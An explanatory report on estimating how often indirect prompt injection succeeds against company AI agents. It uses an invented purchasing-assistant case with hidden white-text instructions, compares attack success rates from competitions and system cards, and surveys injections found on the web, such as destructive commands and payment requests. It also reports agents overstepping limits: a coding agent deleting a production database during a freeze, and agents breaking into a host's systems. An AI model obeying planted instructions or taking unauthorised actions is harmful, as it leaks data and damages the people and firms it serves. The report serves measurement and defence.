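# How often indirect prompt injection succeeds inside companies, and why the rate is hard to measure

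## What an incident rate would count

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker places instructions in something the software will later read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and the software may then act on them as though they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the software itself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

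Companies have since connected such systems to their mailboxes, files and purchasing software, and they and their insurers want to know how often the attack succeeds there. No one has published a credible figure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how insurance for AI systems might work, calls the true incidence of AI failure inside enterprises unknown and notes that firms keep failures quiet to protect their reputations. The rate is also hard to measure because people count different events as a "successful" prompt injection and divide by different totals.

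### A supplier's quotation

In an invented example, a manufacturer gives its buyers a purchasing assistant. The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that can take actions through tools. It can open files, look up past orders, draft purchase orders and send email. A buyer asks it to compare three quotations for 400 valves and draft an order for the best one. One supplier has hidden a paragraph in its PDF by using white type on the white background. A person who opens the file won't see the paragraph, but the software that extracts the text picks it up along with the prices. The paragraph contains instructions for any AI system processing the file to rank this supplier first and email the competing quotations to an outside address.

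The application now combines the company's standing instructions, the buyer's request and the contents of the three files into one long text, and passes it to the model. The model computes a likely next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in that procedure marks the company's sentences as instructions and the supplier's as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that the familiar comparison with SQL injection is misleading. SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases, also disguises commands as data, but a database engine can keep the two apart, so programmers can fix the vulnerability. A language model has no such separation. Developers can make the attack harder, for instance by marking outside text as data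 or by training the model to give instructions in it less priority, but he doubts that they can ever rule it out. In his own example, which resembles the valve case, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his that instructs the system to approve him.

Greshake and colleagues listed several ways hostile text can reach an AI system, including web pages that a search retrieves, emails, code repositories and images. They also described short injections that direct the system to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that the attack may need no input from the user. An assistant that sorts incoming mail by itself would be an example. A count of sessions (a session is one task or conversation that an AI system carries out for a user or a workflow) therefore includes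 work that no person started and perhaps no person watched.

In direct prompt injection, by contrast, the user is the attacker, as when the buyer himself types something designed to get the assistant past the company's spending limit. The distinction is less clear when a user copies a passage from an attacker's web page and pastes it into a chatbot without reading it properly, a trick that Greshake and colleagues also describe. In a log that records only "user input", the attacker's passage would look the same as an attack the buyer wrote himself.

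Agents also cause harm without an attacker. The assistant might order 400 boxes of ten valves because it misread the pack size, which would look much like sabotage to the accounts department. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and sorted them by cause. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injection. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, 76 were prompt injection. In a typical case without an attacker, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes.

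The figure of 2 in 72 is not enough to conclude that injection is rare outside the laboratory, because a successful injection can go unnoticed. A team would notice a missing database, but if an injection gave a supplier his rivals' prices, nothing would be missing. The labels are also uncertain. Wang, Alam and colleagues had an AI model classify the 72 incidents without seeing the existing labels. It disagreed with those labels on whether there had been an attacker in six incidents, which is a lot given that the labels recorded an attacker in only ten.

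### Attempt, compliance, incident

An attempt occurs when a hostile instruction reaches the text that a deployed AI system is processing. The white paragraph on the supplier's server becomes an attempt only when the assistant loads the file. Compliance means the system follows the instruction, whether or not harm results. An incident occurs when compliance in a real deployment causes an unauthorised disclosure, an unauthorised action or an altered output. The manufacturer has had an incident if the assistant follows the white paragraph and sends the rival quotations outside the company.

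Many real cases are less clear-cut. Suppose the assistant sends nothing but ranks the hostile supplier first. That is an altered output, and so an incident, only if the supplier would not have come first anyway. To find out, someone has to rerun the comparison without the white paragraph, which few companies would think to do. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a similar situation, in which a provider controls only the content attached to its own product, the facts about the product stay accurate, and the user makes the final choice. The researchers criticize most tests for stopping at what the agent recommends, so they measured whether the user then approved the product. Compared with neutral content, the hostile content raised approval by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The users were AI models,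 so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to human buyers.

A biased recommendation could count as a success for the attacker when it appears, when the buyer accepts it, or only if the valves turn out to be a bad purchase. A finance director would probably choose the last option and count far fewer cases. Wang, Alam and colleagues require the agent to take an action through a tool, which excludes a skewed comparison that only appears on a screen. Greshake and colleagues included manipulated summaries in their 2023 list of threats. The definition used here also covers such output, so it includes incidents that nobody may ever be able to confirm.

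In another case, the assistant tries to email the quotations, but the company's mail gateway blocks the message. This is compliance without disclosure, though the session still contains an incident if the ranking also changed. Someone testing the model would count a successful attack, while the security team would count a blocked one. Public collections treat such cases inconsistently. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, organisations seldom report controls that worked. The incident index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does include thwarted misuse, but counts it together with realised harm and allegations from lawsuits.

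A count of incidents in company deployments has to exclude researchers' tests. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, is among the best-known examples of indirect prompt injection, but a demonstration of that kind shows that an attack can work without showing that a criminal has used it. The case studies in MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) include both real attacks and realistic exercises by testers, and the exercises would have to be left out. Tests are useful for measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Gavish describes Google measuring this rate with simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs, run with and without a given defence. Such a test measures only one factor of the incident rate.

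### From sessions to incidents

The factors multiply. If a company runs $S$ sessions a year, and a session meets at most one hostile text, the expected number of incidents is

$$I = S \times p_{\text{meet}} \times p_{\text{comply}} \times p_{\text{harm}}$$

where $p_{\text{meet}}$ is the chance that a session meets hostile text, $p_{\text{comply}}$ the chance that the system then follows it, and $p_{\text{harm}}$ the chance that following it causes a disclosure, an action or an altered output that nobody authorised.

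The numbers in this example are invented for easy arithmetic. A firm runs 1,000,000 sessions a year, and ten of them contain hostile text. The system follows the hostile instructions in 5% of those ten, and half of the times it does so cause harm. That gives 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 incidents a year, or one every four years.

Each probability applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so filling in the formula with averages from different sources can give the wrong result. Suppose half of all firms encounter 19 hostile texts a year and comply with 9% of them, while the other half encounter one and comply with 1%. The average firm still encounters ten, and the average compliance rate across firms is still 5%. But the expected number of incidents per firm is now 0.43, because the firms that comply more often also encounter more hostile texts. Attackers would produce this pattern if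 they targeted firms where attacks work more often.

The factor $p_{\text{meet}}$ usually gets too little scrutiny. A vendor can test compliance in a laboratory, but how much hostile text reaches a company's assistants depends on who wants to attack that company and on what its assistants read. If a thousand of the million sessions met hostile text instead of ten, the same 5% compliance would bring 25 incidents a year, so a low attack success rate does not by itself mean few incidents.

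### From incidents to public reports

Outsiders mostly see reports, and an incident has to pass further filters to become one. Someone at the company must detect that something went wrong, attribute it correctly to hostile text and disclose it:

$$R = I \times p_{\text{detect}} \times p_{\text{attribute}} \times p_{\text{disclose}}$$

In the valves case, a clerk would have to notice the odd email, an engineer would have to trace it to white text in a PDF rather than dismiss it as a glitch, and the company would have to tell someone outside. The table covers both halves of the chain for the invented firm and for 10,000 firms like it.

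| Stage | Invented share that passes | One firm, per year | 10,000 firms, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | – | 1,000,000 | 10 billion |
| Attempts | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Compliances | 5% | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Incidents | 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Detected | 20% | 0.05 | 500 |
| Correctly attributed | 50% | 0.025 | 250 |
| Publicly disclosed | 10% | 0.0025 | 25 |

So 2,500 incidents leave 25 public reports. The three filters together let through 1%, a share one can call visibility.

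An outside researcher who has only the 25 reports must estimate the number of incidents by dividing by the visibility, the share of incidents that become public, which he does not know. At 1% visibility, he gets 2,500 incidents. If companies were alert and candid enough that half of all incidents became public, the same 25 reports would mean 50 incidents. An individual firm would have an incident every four years in the first case and every two hundred years in the second. Reading the 25 reports more carefully cannot settle which is right. Chance variation in the count matters much less. If incidents are independent, 25 reports in a year are compatible with a long-run average of roughly 16 to 37, whereas the two visibility figures give answers that differ by a factor of fifty.

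Trends are ambiguous in the same way. Reports could double next year because incidents doubled, because firms ran twice as many sessions, or because disclosure rose from 10% to 20%. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts of AI incidents in general mix the propensity to report, the amount of exposure and the harm per unit of exposure. They also list filters beyond those above: a record of the event must survive, a database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If two of these extra filters each let 80% through, the 25 reports become 16 entries. They argue that the biases also compound, favouring acute and dramatic events with a vocal English-speaking victim. An injection that slightly skews a ranking of valve suppliers would therefore be less likely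 to be counted.

They argue that public records can supply a lower bound, since actual harm cannot be less than what is already on file. That holds only if the records are correct. Wang, Alam and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 records they collected, and found a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of Swedish television when the broadcaster's own investigation had found human error. Records also differ widely in how many cases they cover. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives one record to a whole malware campaign, however many victims it had, and states that none of its counts estimates incidence. In a case study on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found twelve database entries for 2025 that together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

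### Per session, per attempt or per company

A base rate is a number of incidents divided by a stated quantity of exposure, and the choice of exposure changes how the same facts sound. The invented firm's 0.25 incidents a year amount to one per four million sessions, which most people would call negligible. They are also one per forty attempts. And if incidents strike independently, the chance that a firm has at least one in a given year is

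$$1 - e^{-0.25} \approx 0.22$$

so about 22% of firms suffer an incident every year, which no board would call negligible.

The last figure assumes that incidents are independent. If they came in batches of five, for example because the assistant repeatedly consulted a folder containing one poisoned file, the number of incidents would be the same but only about 5% of firms would have any in a given year. If the number of sessions doubled and everything else stayed fixed, the rate per session would not change, but the share of firms hit would rise from 22% to 39%. A developer comparing two versions of a product wants the rate per attempt or per session. An insurer selling annual policies to companies needs the rate per company-year, because using the developer's number would misprice the policies badly.

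Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form of question that makes the choice explicit: among which subjects, with what opportunity for harm, how many events of what kind, over what period? In the valve example, the question might be: among sessions in which a purchasing assistant reads a document from outside the company, how many a year end in an unauthorised disclosure? The denominator then excludes sessions in which the assistant reads only internal files. If the firm counted those sessions, it could lower its rate merely by using the assistant for more internal work.

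Published sources seldom give enough information to calculate a rate. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, examined this year's documented cases of AI agents overstepping their limits and found an exposure denominator in only one source, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on 122 test runs. Ten of those runs contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Even with a denominator, a careless reader could confuse the share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action (10 in 122) with the average number of unsanctioned actions per run (19 in 122).

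### The dark figure and the false alarm

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for offences that never enter any record. In the worked example, the dark figure is 2,475 of the 2,500 incidents if the record is public reports, and 2,000 if it is what the firms themselves detected. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the idea to AI agents and treat the gap as built into the evidence, because the organisation that operates the agent usually also controls the record. Researchers can find burglaries missing from police files by asking people whether anyone has broken into their homes. A similar survey would miss a buyer who received a slightly wrong ranking, because the buyer wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong.

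The size of the dark figure depends partly on sensitivity, the share of true cases that a detector, reviewer or survey question picks up. Lemieux and Abouzeid give examples, none involving prompt injection, of how low sensitivity can be even among specialists. The AI developer Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests, and its first scan missed one of four. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's first automated scan afterward found a quarter of the secrets that a later reconstruction recovered. These figures, 75% and 25%, may overstate sensitivity, because each total includes only what someone eventually found.

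Detectors can also overcount attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags, and when true cases are rare, even a tiny rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If the invented firm's detector caught nine of its ten hostile sessions and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would raise nine true alarms a year and about 1,000 false ones. Reporting all 1,009 as attacks would overstate the number of attempts about a hundredfold, and the firm still wouldn't know whether any of them had done harm.

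*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) illustrates this arithmetic with a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search flagged 20,350 pages, and reviewers found real injections in 9,676 of them. Many of the rest were pages such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The search flagged only about nine in every million harmless pages, which is an excellent rate for a filter, but these false alarms made up more than half of the flagged pages. The search's sensitivity is unknown because reviewers never saw pages whose hostile text used none of the listed phrases.

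## Controlled tests of how often attacks succeed

Compliance is the only factor in the incident formula that outsiders can measure without a company's cooperation. They set up an agent, plant the hostile text themselves and record what the agent does. Developers have published attack success rates of both 0% and 78.6% this year, and much of the difference comes from the choice of test.

### How a test works

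To test the valve company's purchasing assistant, a tester first writes an ordinary task, such as comparing three quotations. The tester then chooses a place where an outsider could plant text (a supplier's PDF), a harmful action for the text to cause (emailing the rival quotations to a stranger) and a rule for recognising success, such as the outgoing email containing a competitor's price. An attacker supplies the hostile text, and the tester divides the number of successes by the number of tries. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), tested agents with tools in this way.

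Some tests use a fixed list of known attacks, so the tester can repeat exactly the same test on every model. Others use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that rewrites the attack after seeing how a model responds. The two methods can produce very different success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

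Developers also drop tests once their models pass them. Anthropic retired one benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model). OpenAI has dropped two of its own for the same reason. The remaining tests are the ones models still fail, so they are useful for comparing models, but their failure rates don't indicate how a model handles the average hostile email.

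### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, a three-week competition on the platform of the security firm Gray Swan, sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Members of the public competed for a share of $40,000 by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which the agent used tools such as email, worked on code or operated a computer screen. In one, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing message contains text meant to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

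In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model then scored the agent's reply to the user, chiefly on whether it concealed what had happened. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 tries by 464 people, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

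Unlike a dishonest supplier, participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action would count as a success, and could try again as soon as they saw the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

The warning is right, but 3.2% shouldn't be called an upper bound, because it averages over everything people typed, including first drafts and beginners' efforts. A careful attacker would practise on his own copy of the product and send only the text that worked. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. Against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 53% of the attacks worked.

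Requiring attacks to pass both judges lowers the figure further. Compliance, as defined earlier, does not require the agent to hide anything from its user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of tries, and its reply also passed the judge in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 passed both judges in only 24% of the tries where it took the harmful action, so its compliance rate was about 2%, compared with the 0.5% of tries that passed both judges. Concealment strongly affects whether a company notices an attack, but this report covers it under the detection factor.

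### The newest system cards

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in four ways. The first test used 1,130 attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's competition, chosen because they worked on several models. A single try succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

The other three tests used attackers that Anthropic describes as adaptive. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

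| Setting | Tries | Successful tries, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful tries, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Operating a screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

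The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero in the last row, but that result holds only with "auto mode", a pair of safeguards that scan incoming content and block dangerous actions. If the 1,290 tries were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.23% (at 95% confidence). Tries within one scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, in which case attackers might still be able to break up to 2.3% of similar ones.

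OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two results for indirect injection. In the company's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so 0.21% succeeded. In a test using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. The Gray Swan result deserves more weight because OpenAI also uses its automated attacker in training, and a high score against that attacker may partly reflect that training.

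Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. According to the card's summary, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

### Why one model gets several scores

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reports 20.0% and OpenAI reports 27.0% on what sounds like the same test, Gray Swan's attacks with 15 tries. But OpenAI's set of attacks was larger and drew on a second round of the competition. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe, especially since Astra ran with safeguards and Opus 5 ran without them.

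Measured attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 vary even more widely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. Anthropic tested the model in its browser extension against an attacker that combines many known techniques.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all tries (Dziemian and colleagues) | 0.5% |
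| Successful competition attacks, run again (Dziemian and colleagues) | 2.5% |
| Very strong attacks, one try (The Decoder) | 4.7% |
| Very strong attacks, ten tries (The Decoder) | 33.6% |
| Very strong attacks, 100 tries (The Decoder) | 63% |
| Browser, model alone (Anthropic) | 8.0% |
| Browser, with improved safeguards (Anthropic) | 1.4% |

A vendor could truthfully quote an attack success rate of 0.5% and a critic 63%. The figures differ largely because of the number of tries, and also because of differences in the strength of the attacks and in the safeguards.

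The agent's tools matter at least as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 tries in a coding environment, but that a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th try, that rate had reached 78.6%. The Opus 5 card lists rates for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, of 0.45% in coding and 29.7% in browsing, both without safeguards. Extended thinking has no consistent effect. With it, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was lower in coding (7.03%, against 17.44% without it) but higher in browsing (31.5%, against 17.8%).

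Differences of this kind can reverse a ranking. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna in OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, which makes Luna the safest. On the Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card, the rates within 15 tries were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, which makes Luna the least safe. A company choosing between them would need to know which test is more like its own use, and it can't learn that from either result.

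The term "adaptive" also covers more than one kind of test. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacking program practised on the scenarios with an earlier set of models and then attacked the new ones. Its success rate was 7.03% against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was among the models the program practised on, part of that improvement would disappear once the program had also practised on Opus 5. In earlier cards, Anthropic also reported a live contest in which people attacked its latest model directly, but the one for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out.

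A cleaner comparison would change only one condition at a time. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) proposes an adaptive method along these lines, drawn from a study of 14 models.

### One try and many tries

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

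$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every try fails. If each email has a $p$ = 1% chance of success and the attacker sends $k$ = 100 emails, the chance that all of them fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

But the tries are rarely independent. Suppose a tester has ten scenarios. Nine are immune, and in the tenth each try works 10% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%. After 100 tries per scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the tenth and none of the others, which is 10% of scenarios rather than the 63% the formula predicts.

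The published results look much more like this second case. For Opus 5 in coding, 200 tries at a 0.56% success rate should break about 67% of scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but the attacker broke 13. In the test with a screen, the formula predicts about nine of 14, but the attacker broke one, so all of the roughly 15 successful tries hit the same scenario. For Opus 4.5 against very strong attacks, a 4.7% success rate per try predicts 99% after 100 tries, but the measured figure was 63%.

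The formula can also give too low an estimate, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries. In the public competition, successes against several models began to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 tries, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. Outside a laboratory, however, each further try raises the chance that someone notices the attack, as Anthropic points out.

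Attacks on different companies can also succeed or fail together. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If an attacker sends such a text to a hundred firms that use the same assistant, it may well work at most of them or at hardly any. The expected number of successes is the same as if the outcomes were independent, but an insurer that covers all hundred firms would face long quiet periods and then many claims at once.

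### From a success rate to an incident rate

An attack success rate applies only to sessions that contain hostile text, and the easiest mistake is to multiply it by a company's total use. The invented manufacturer runs a million sessions a year, but only ten contain hostile text. At a success rate of 0.5%, it should expect 0.05 incidents a year, or one every twenty years on average. Multiplying the rate by all million sessions would wrongly give 5,000 incidents a year.

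Controlled tests set the rate at which the model encounters attacks to 100% by design. For its browsing test, for example, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the attack. This is sensible for measuring compliance, because an attack that the model never reads does not test its defences. However, the result does not measure how often a company's assistant encounters an attack. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low success rates are a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. That would be true if many of those inputs were hostile, but the competition could not measure how many are.

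A second difficulty is that testers choose the attacks. Much of the hostile text a company meets may be cruder than a prize-winning contest entry, while a determined thief who has studied the company's assistant may write something better than any entry. Trials that use instructions researchers collected from real web pages better reflect ordinary attacks.

Anthropic's browsing test ran in Claude Cowork, its product for office work. The card gives an attack success rate of 3.70% for Opus 5 with no safeguards and 0% in auto mode. But Cowork never runs without safeguards, and customers who leave auto mode off still have the safeguard that scans incoming content. Anthropic didn't test that configuration because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest setting, so a company that uses Cowork without auto mode has no published rate for its own setup. The card's results apply even less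 to a company that has connected the model to its own purchasing system, with its own mail gateway and rules on who must approve an order.

A company that uses the formula also has to check how the test defined success. In the competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action, so the success rate already includes most of the harm factor. Multiplying by another 50% for harm, as in the earlier example, would count that step twice.

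Some widely reported scores do not include a compliance rate. *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) claims in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The figure comes from the AI Risk Quadrant, which scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how many ways an attacker can reach them, how much damage they could do if hijacked and what defences they have. The article does not report the number of attacks or a success rate, or indicate that anyone tested an agent inside a working company. The 11% is the share of agents in a category for products with a large attack surface and strong defences. An agent with strong defences and a small attack surface would fall outside that category, so the other 89% did not all fail. A buyer can use such a rating as a checklist of features, but cannot use it in the incident formula.

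Controlled tests can still show that models sometimes follow hostile instructions, as all 13 models in the competition did. They can also measure a safeguard's effect when everything else stays the same. For example, scanning incoming content cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in coding from 0.56% to 0.18%. And they can rank models for one kind of work under one set of attacks, though GPT-5.6's results are a reason not to apply that ranking to other work or attacks.

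If a company knows how many hostile texts its assistant reads each year, a test can also give it a range for the number of incidents. At the competition's lowest and highest success rates, ten hostile texts a year would lead to between 0.05 and 0.85 incidents, and a thousand would lead to between 5 and 85. The hundredfold uncertainty about the number of texts in this example is larger than the 17-fold difference between the most and least vulnerable models in the competition. The upper figure is a ceiling only if the company's attackers are no more successful than the average participant and its assistant is no weaker than the worst agent in the competition. The company can check the second condition by planting harmless test instructions in its own systems, but the first depends on who is attacking it.

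## Hostile instructions found on the public web

Outsiders can search the public web for hostile instructions, but not a company's mailboxes. Several teams searched the web between late 2025 and the summer of 2026 and found thousands of pages containing instructions for AI systems. Most came from site owners who wanted to confuse or turn away the bots that copy their pages, and comparatively few were attempts to steal data or money.

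### How many pages contain instructions

Khodayari and colleagues worked from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched about half of its October 2025 edition. Their phrases matched 27,860 passages, of which two reviewers confirmed 12,075 as real injections. These were on the 9,676 pages mentioned earlier, which belong to 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website). The search covered 1.2 billion pages and 24.8 million hosts, so the rates are

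$$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2\text{ billion}} \approx 8 \text{ per million pages} \qquad \frac{285}{24.8\text{ million}} \approx 11.5 \text{ per million hosts}$$

A few large sites strongly influence the page rate. An operator who adds one line to a site's template adds it to every page, and the average affected host had 34 affected pages. Two hosts together supplied 1,463 pages with the same request for a story. Removing that request from both sites before the crawl would have lowered the page rate by more than 10% and the host rate by less than 1%.

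Host counts can mislead as well. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses directly instead of following links, and found another 1,757 hosts, six times as many as Common Crawl had yielded. But of the 2,042 hosts combined, 1,018 had the same instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, and 1,017 had an injection in the same unusual technical field. The near-identical counts suggest one operator, or one piece of software with that setting, so half of the hosts may reflect a single person's decision. The rates above exclude the extra hosts because the searches looked only for matches and don't show how many hosts were checked in total.

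Many of the instructions would never reach a typical agent. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that a browser doesn't display. An agent reads these injections only if its software passes the headers to the model.

### Who puts them there

In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the injections came from the site's own operator. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders publish on a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and forum posts. These last two groups together account for 2,185 pages. A dishonest valve supplier could use either route to place text on a site the buyer trusts.

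The researchers also sorted the 15,387 injections in the combined collection by apparent aim. An injection can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
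| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections are requests for garbage, such as random numbers, but 157 injections contain destructive commands, such as deleting files. Injections meant to identify bots can be harmless. For example, an employer might hide a line in a job advertisement that tells AI systems to include a certain phrase in any application they write, and then look for that phrase in the applications.

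It isn't obvious which of these instructions a company should count as attempts. A site owner who wants to drive off scrapers isn't targeting the valve manufacturer, but if the purchasing assistant reads his page and fills its comparison with random numbers, the company has still had an incident. The rate is 8 pages per million if every instruction counts, but about a thousand times lower, at most ten pages in 1.2 billion, if only attempts to extract secrets count.

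Google published a similar scan in April 2026, also using Common Crawl. It searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage fitted the rest of the page, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep agents away. One site directed agents to a page that streams endless text. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, and the example Google printed seems to be a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

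The agreement between the two scans is limited evidence that ordinary web pages contain few serious attempts at theft, because both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases and would probably have missed the same text.

### Trends and lifetimes

Google reports that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the number of pages, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If pages were independent, November's total would have to be at least about 90 for a rise of this size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. It would have to be higher still if some sites repeat one line on hundreds of pages, as they did in Khodayari and colleagues' data. A larger February archive could also explain part of the rise, since Common Crawl's editions contain between two and three billion pages and Google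 doesn't mention adjusting for size.

Many injections stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already contained an injection, as did 65.8% of those with a copy from a year earlier. These figures exaggerate how long injections last, because a snapshot is more likely to catch text that stays up for years than text that stays up for a week. A monthly archive may completely miss a page that a fraudster takes down after a few days. The researchers also tracked injections after the crawl, but only those in ordinary page elements. By January 2026, about three months later, 34% of those had gone, in some cases because a listing had expired or a form had changed.

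### Fraud aimed at agents

Security firms have looked more closely at the malicious minority. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases from the company's telemetry (usage and security data that its products send back automatically). Some sites carried instructions for agents to make a donation, buy running shoes or delete a database. Another page advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and contained 24 injections meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an ad checker in actual use.

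Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of the injections in its telemetry aimed at irrelevant output, 14.2% at destroying data and 9.5% at getting past content moderation, but it doesn't give the total. These shares fit 21 cases (six, three and two of them, respectively) about as well as several thousand. Destructive commands made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The two groups define their categories differently, but their sources also matter, because a security company's products are more likely than a general archive to pick up malicious sites.

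In April, Sewani of Forcepoint, another security firm, presented ten live pages in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Text on one page told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another page contained a request for a secret API key, which is a password for software, but the same text mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, so the page may be part of one. A hidden paragraph on another page told AI systems to credit the site's author, suggest hiring him and repeat the word "cows".

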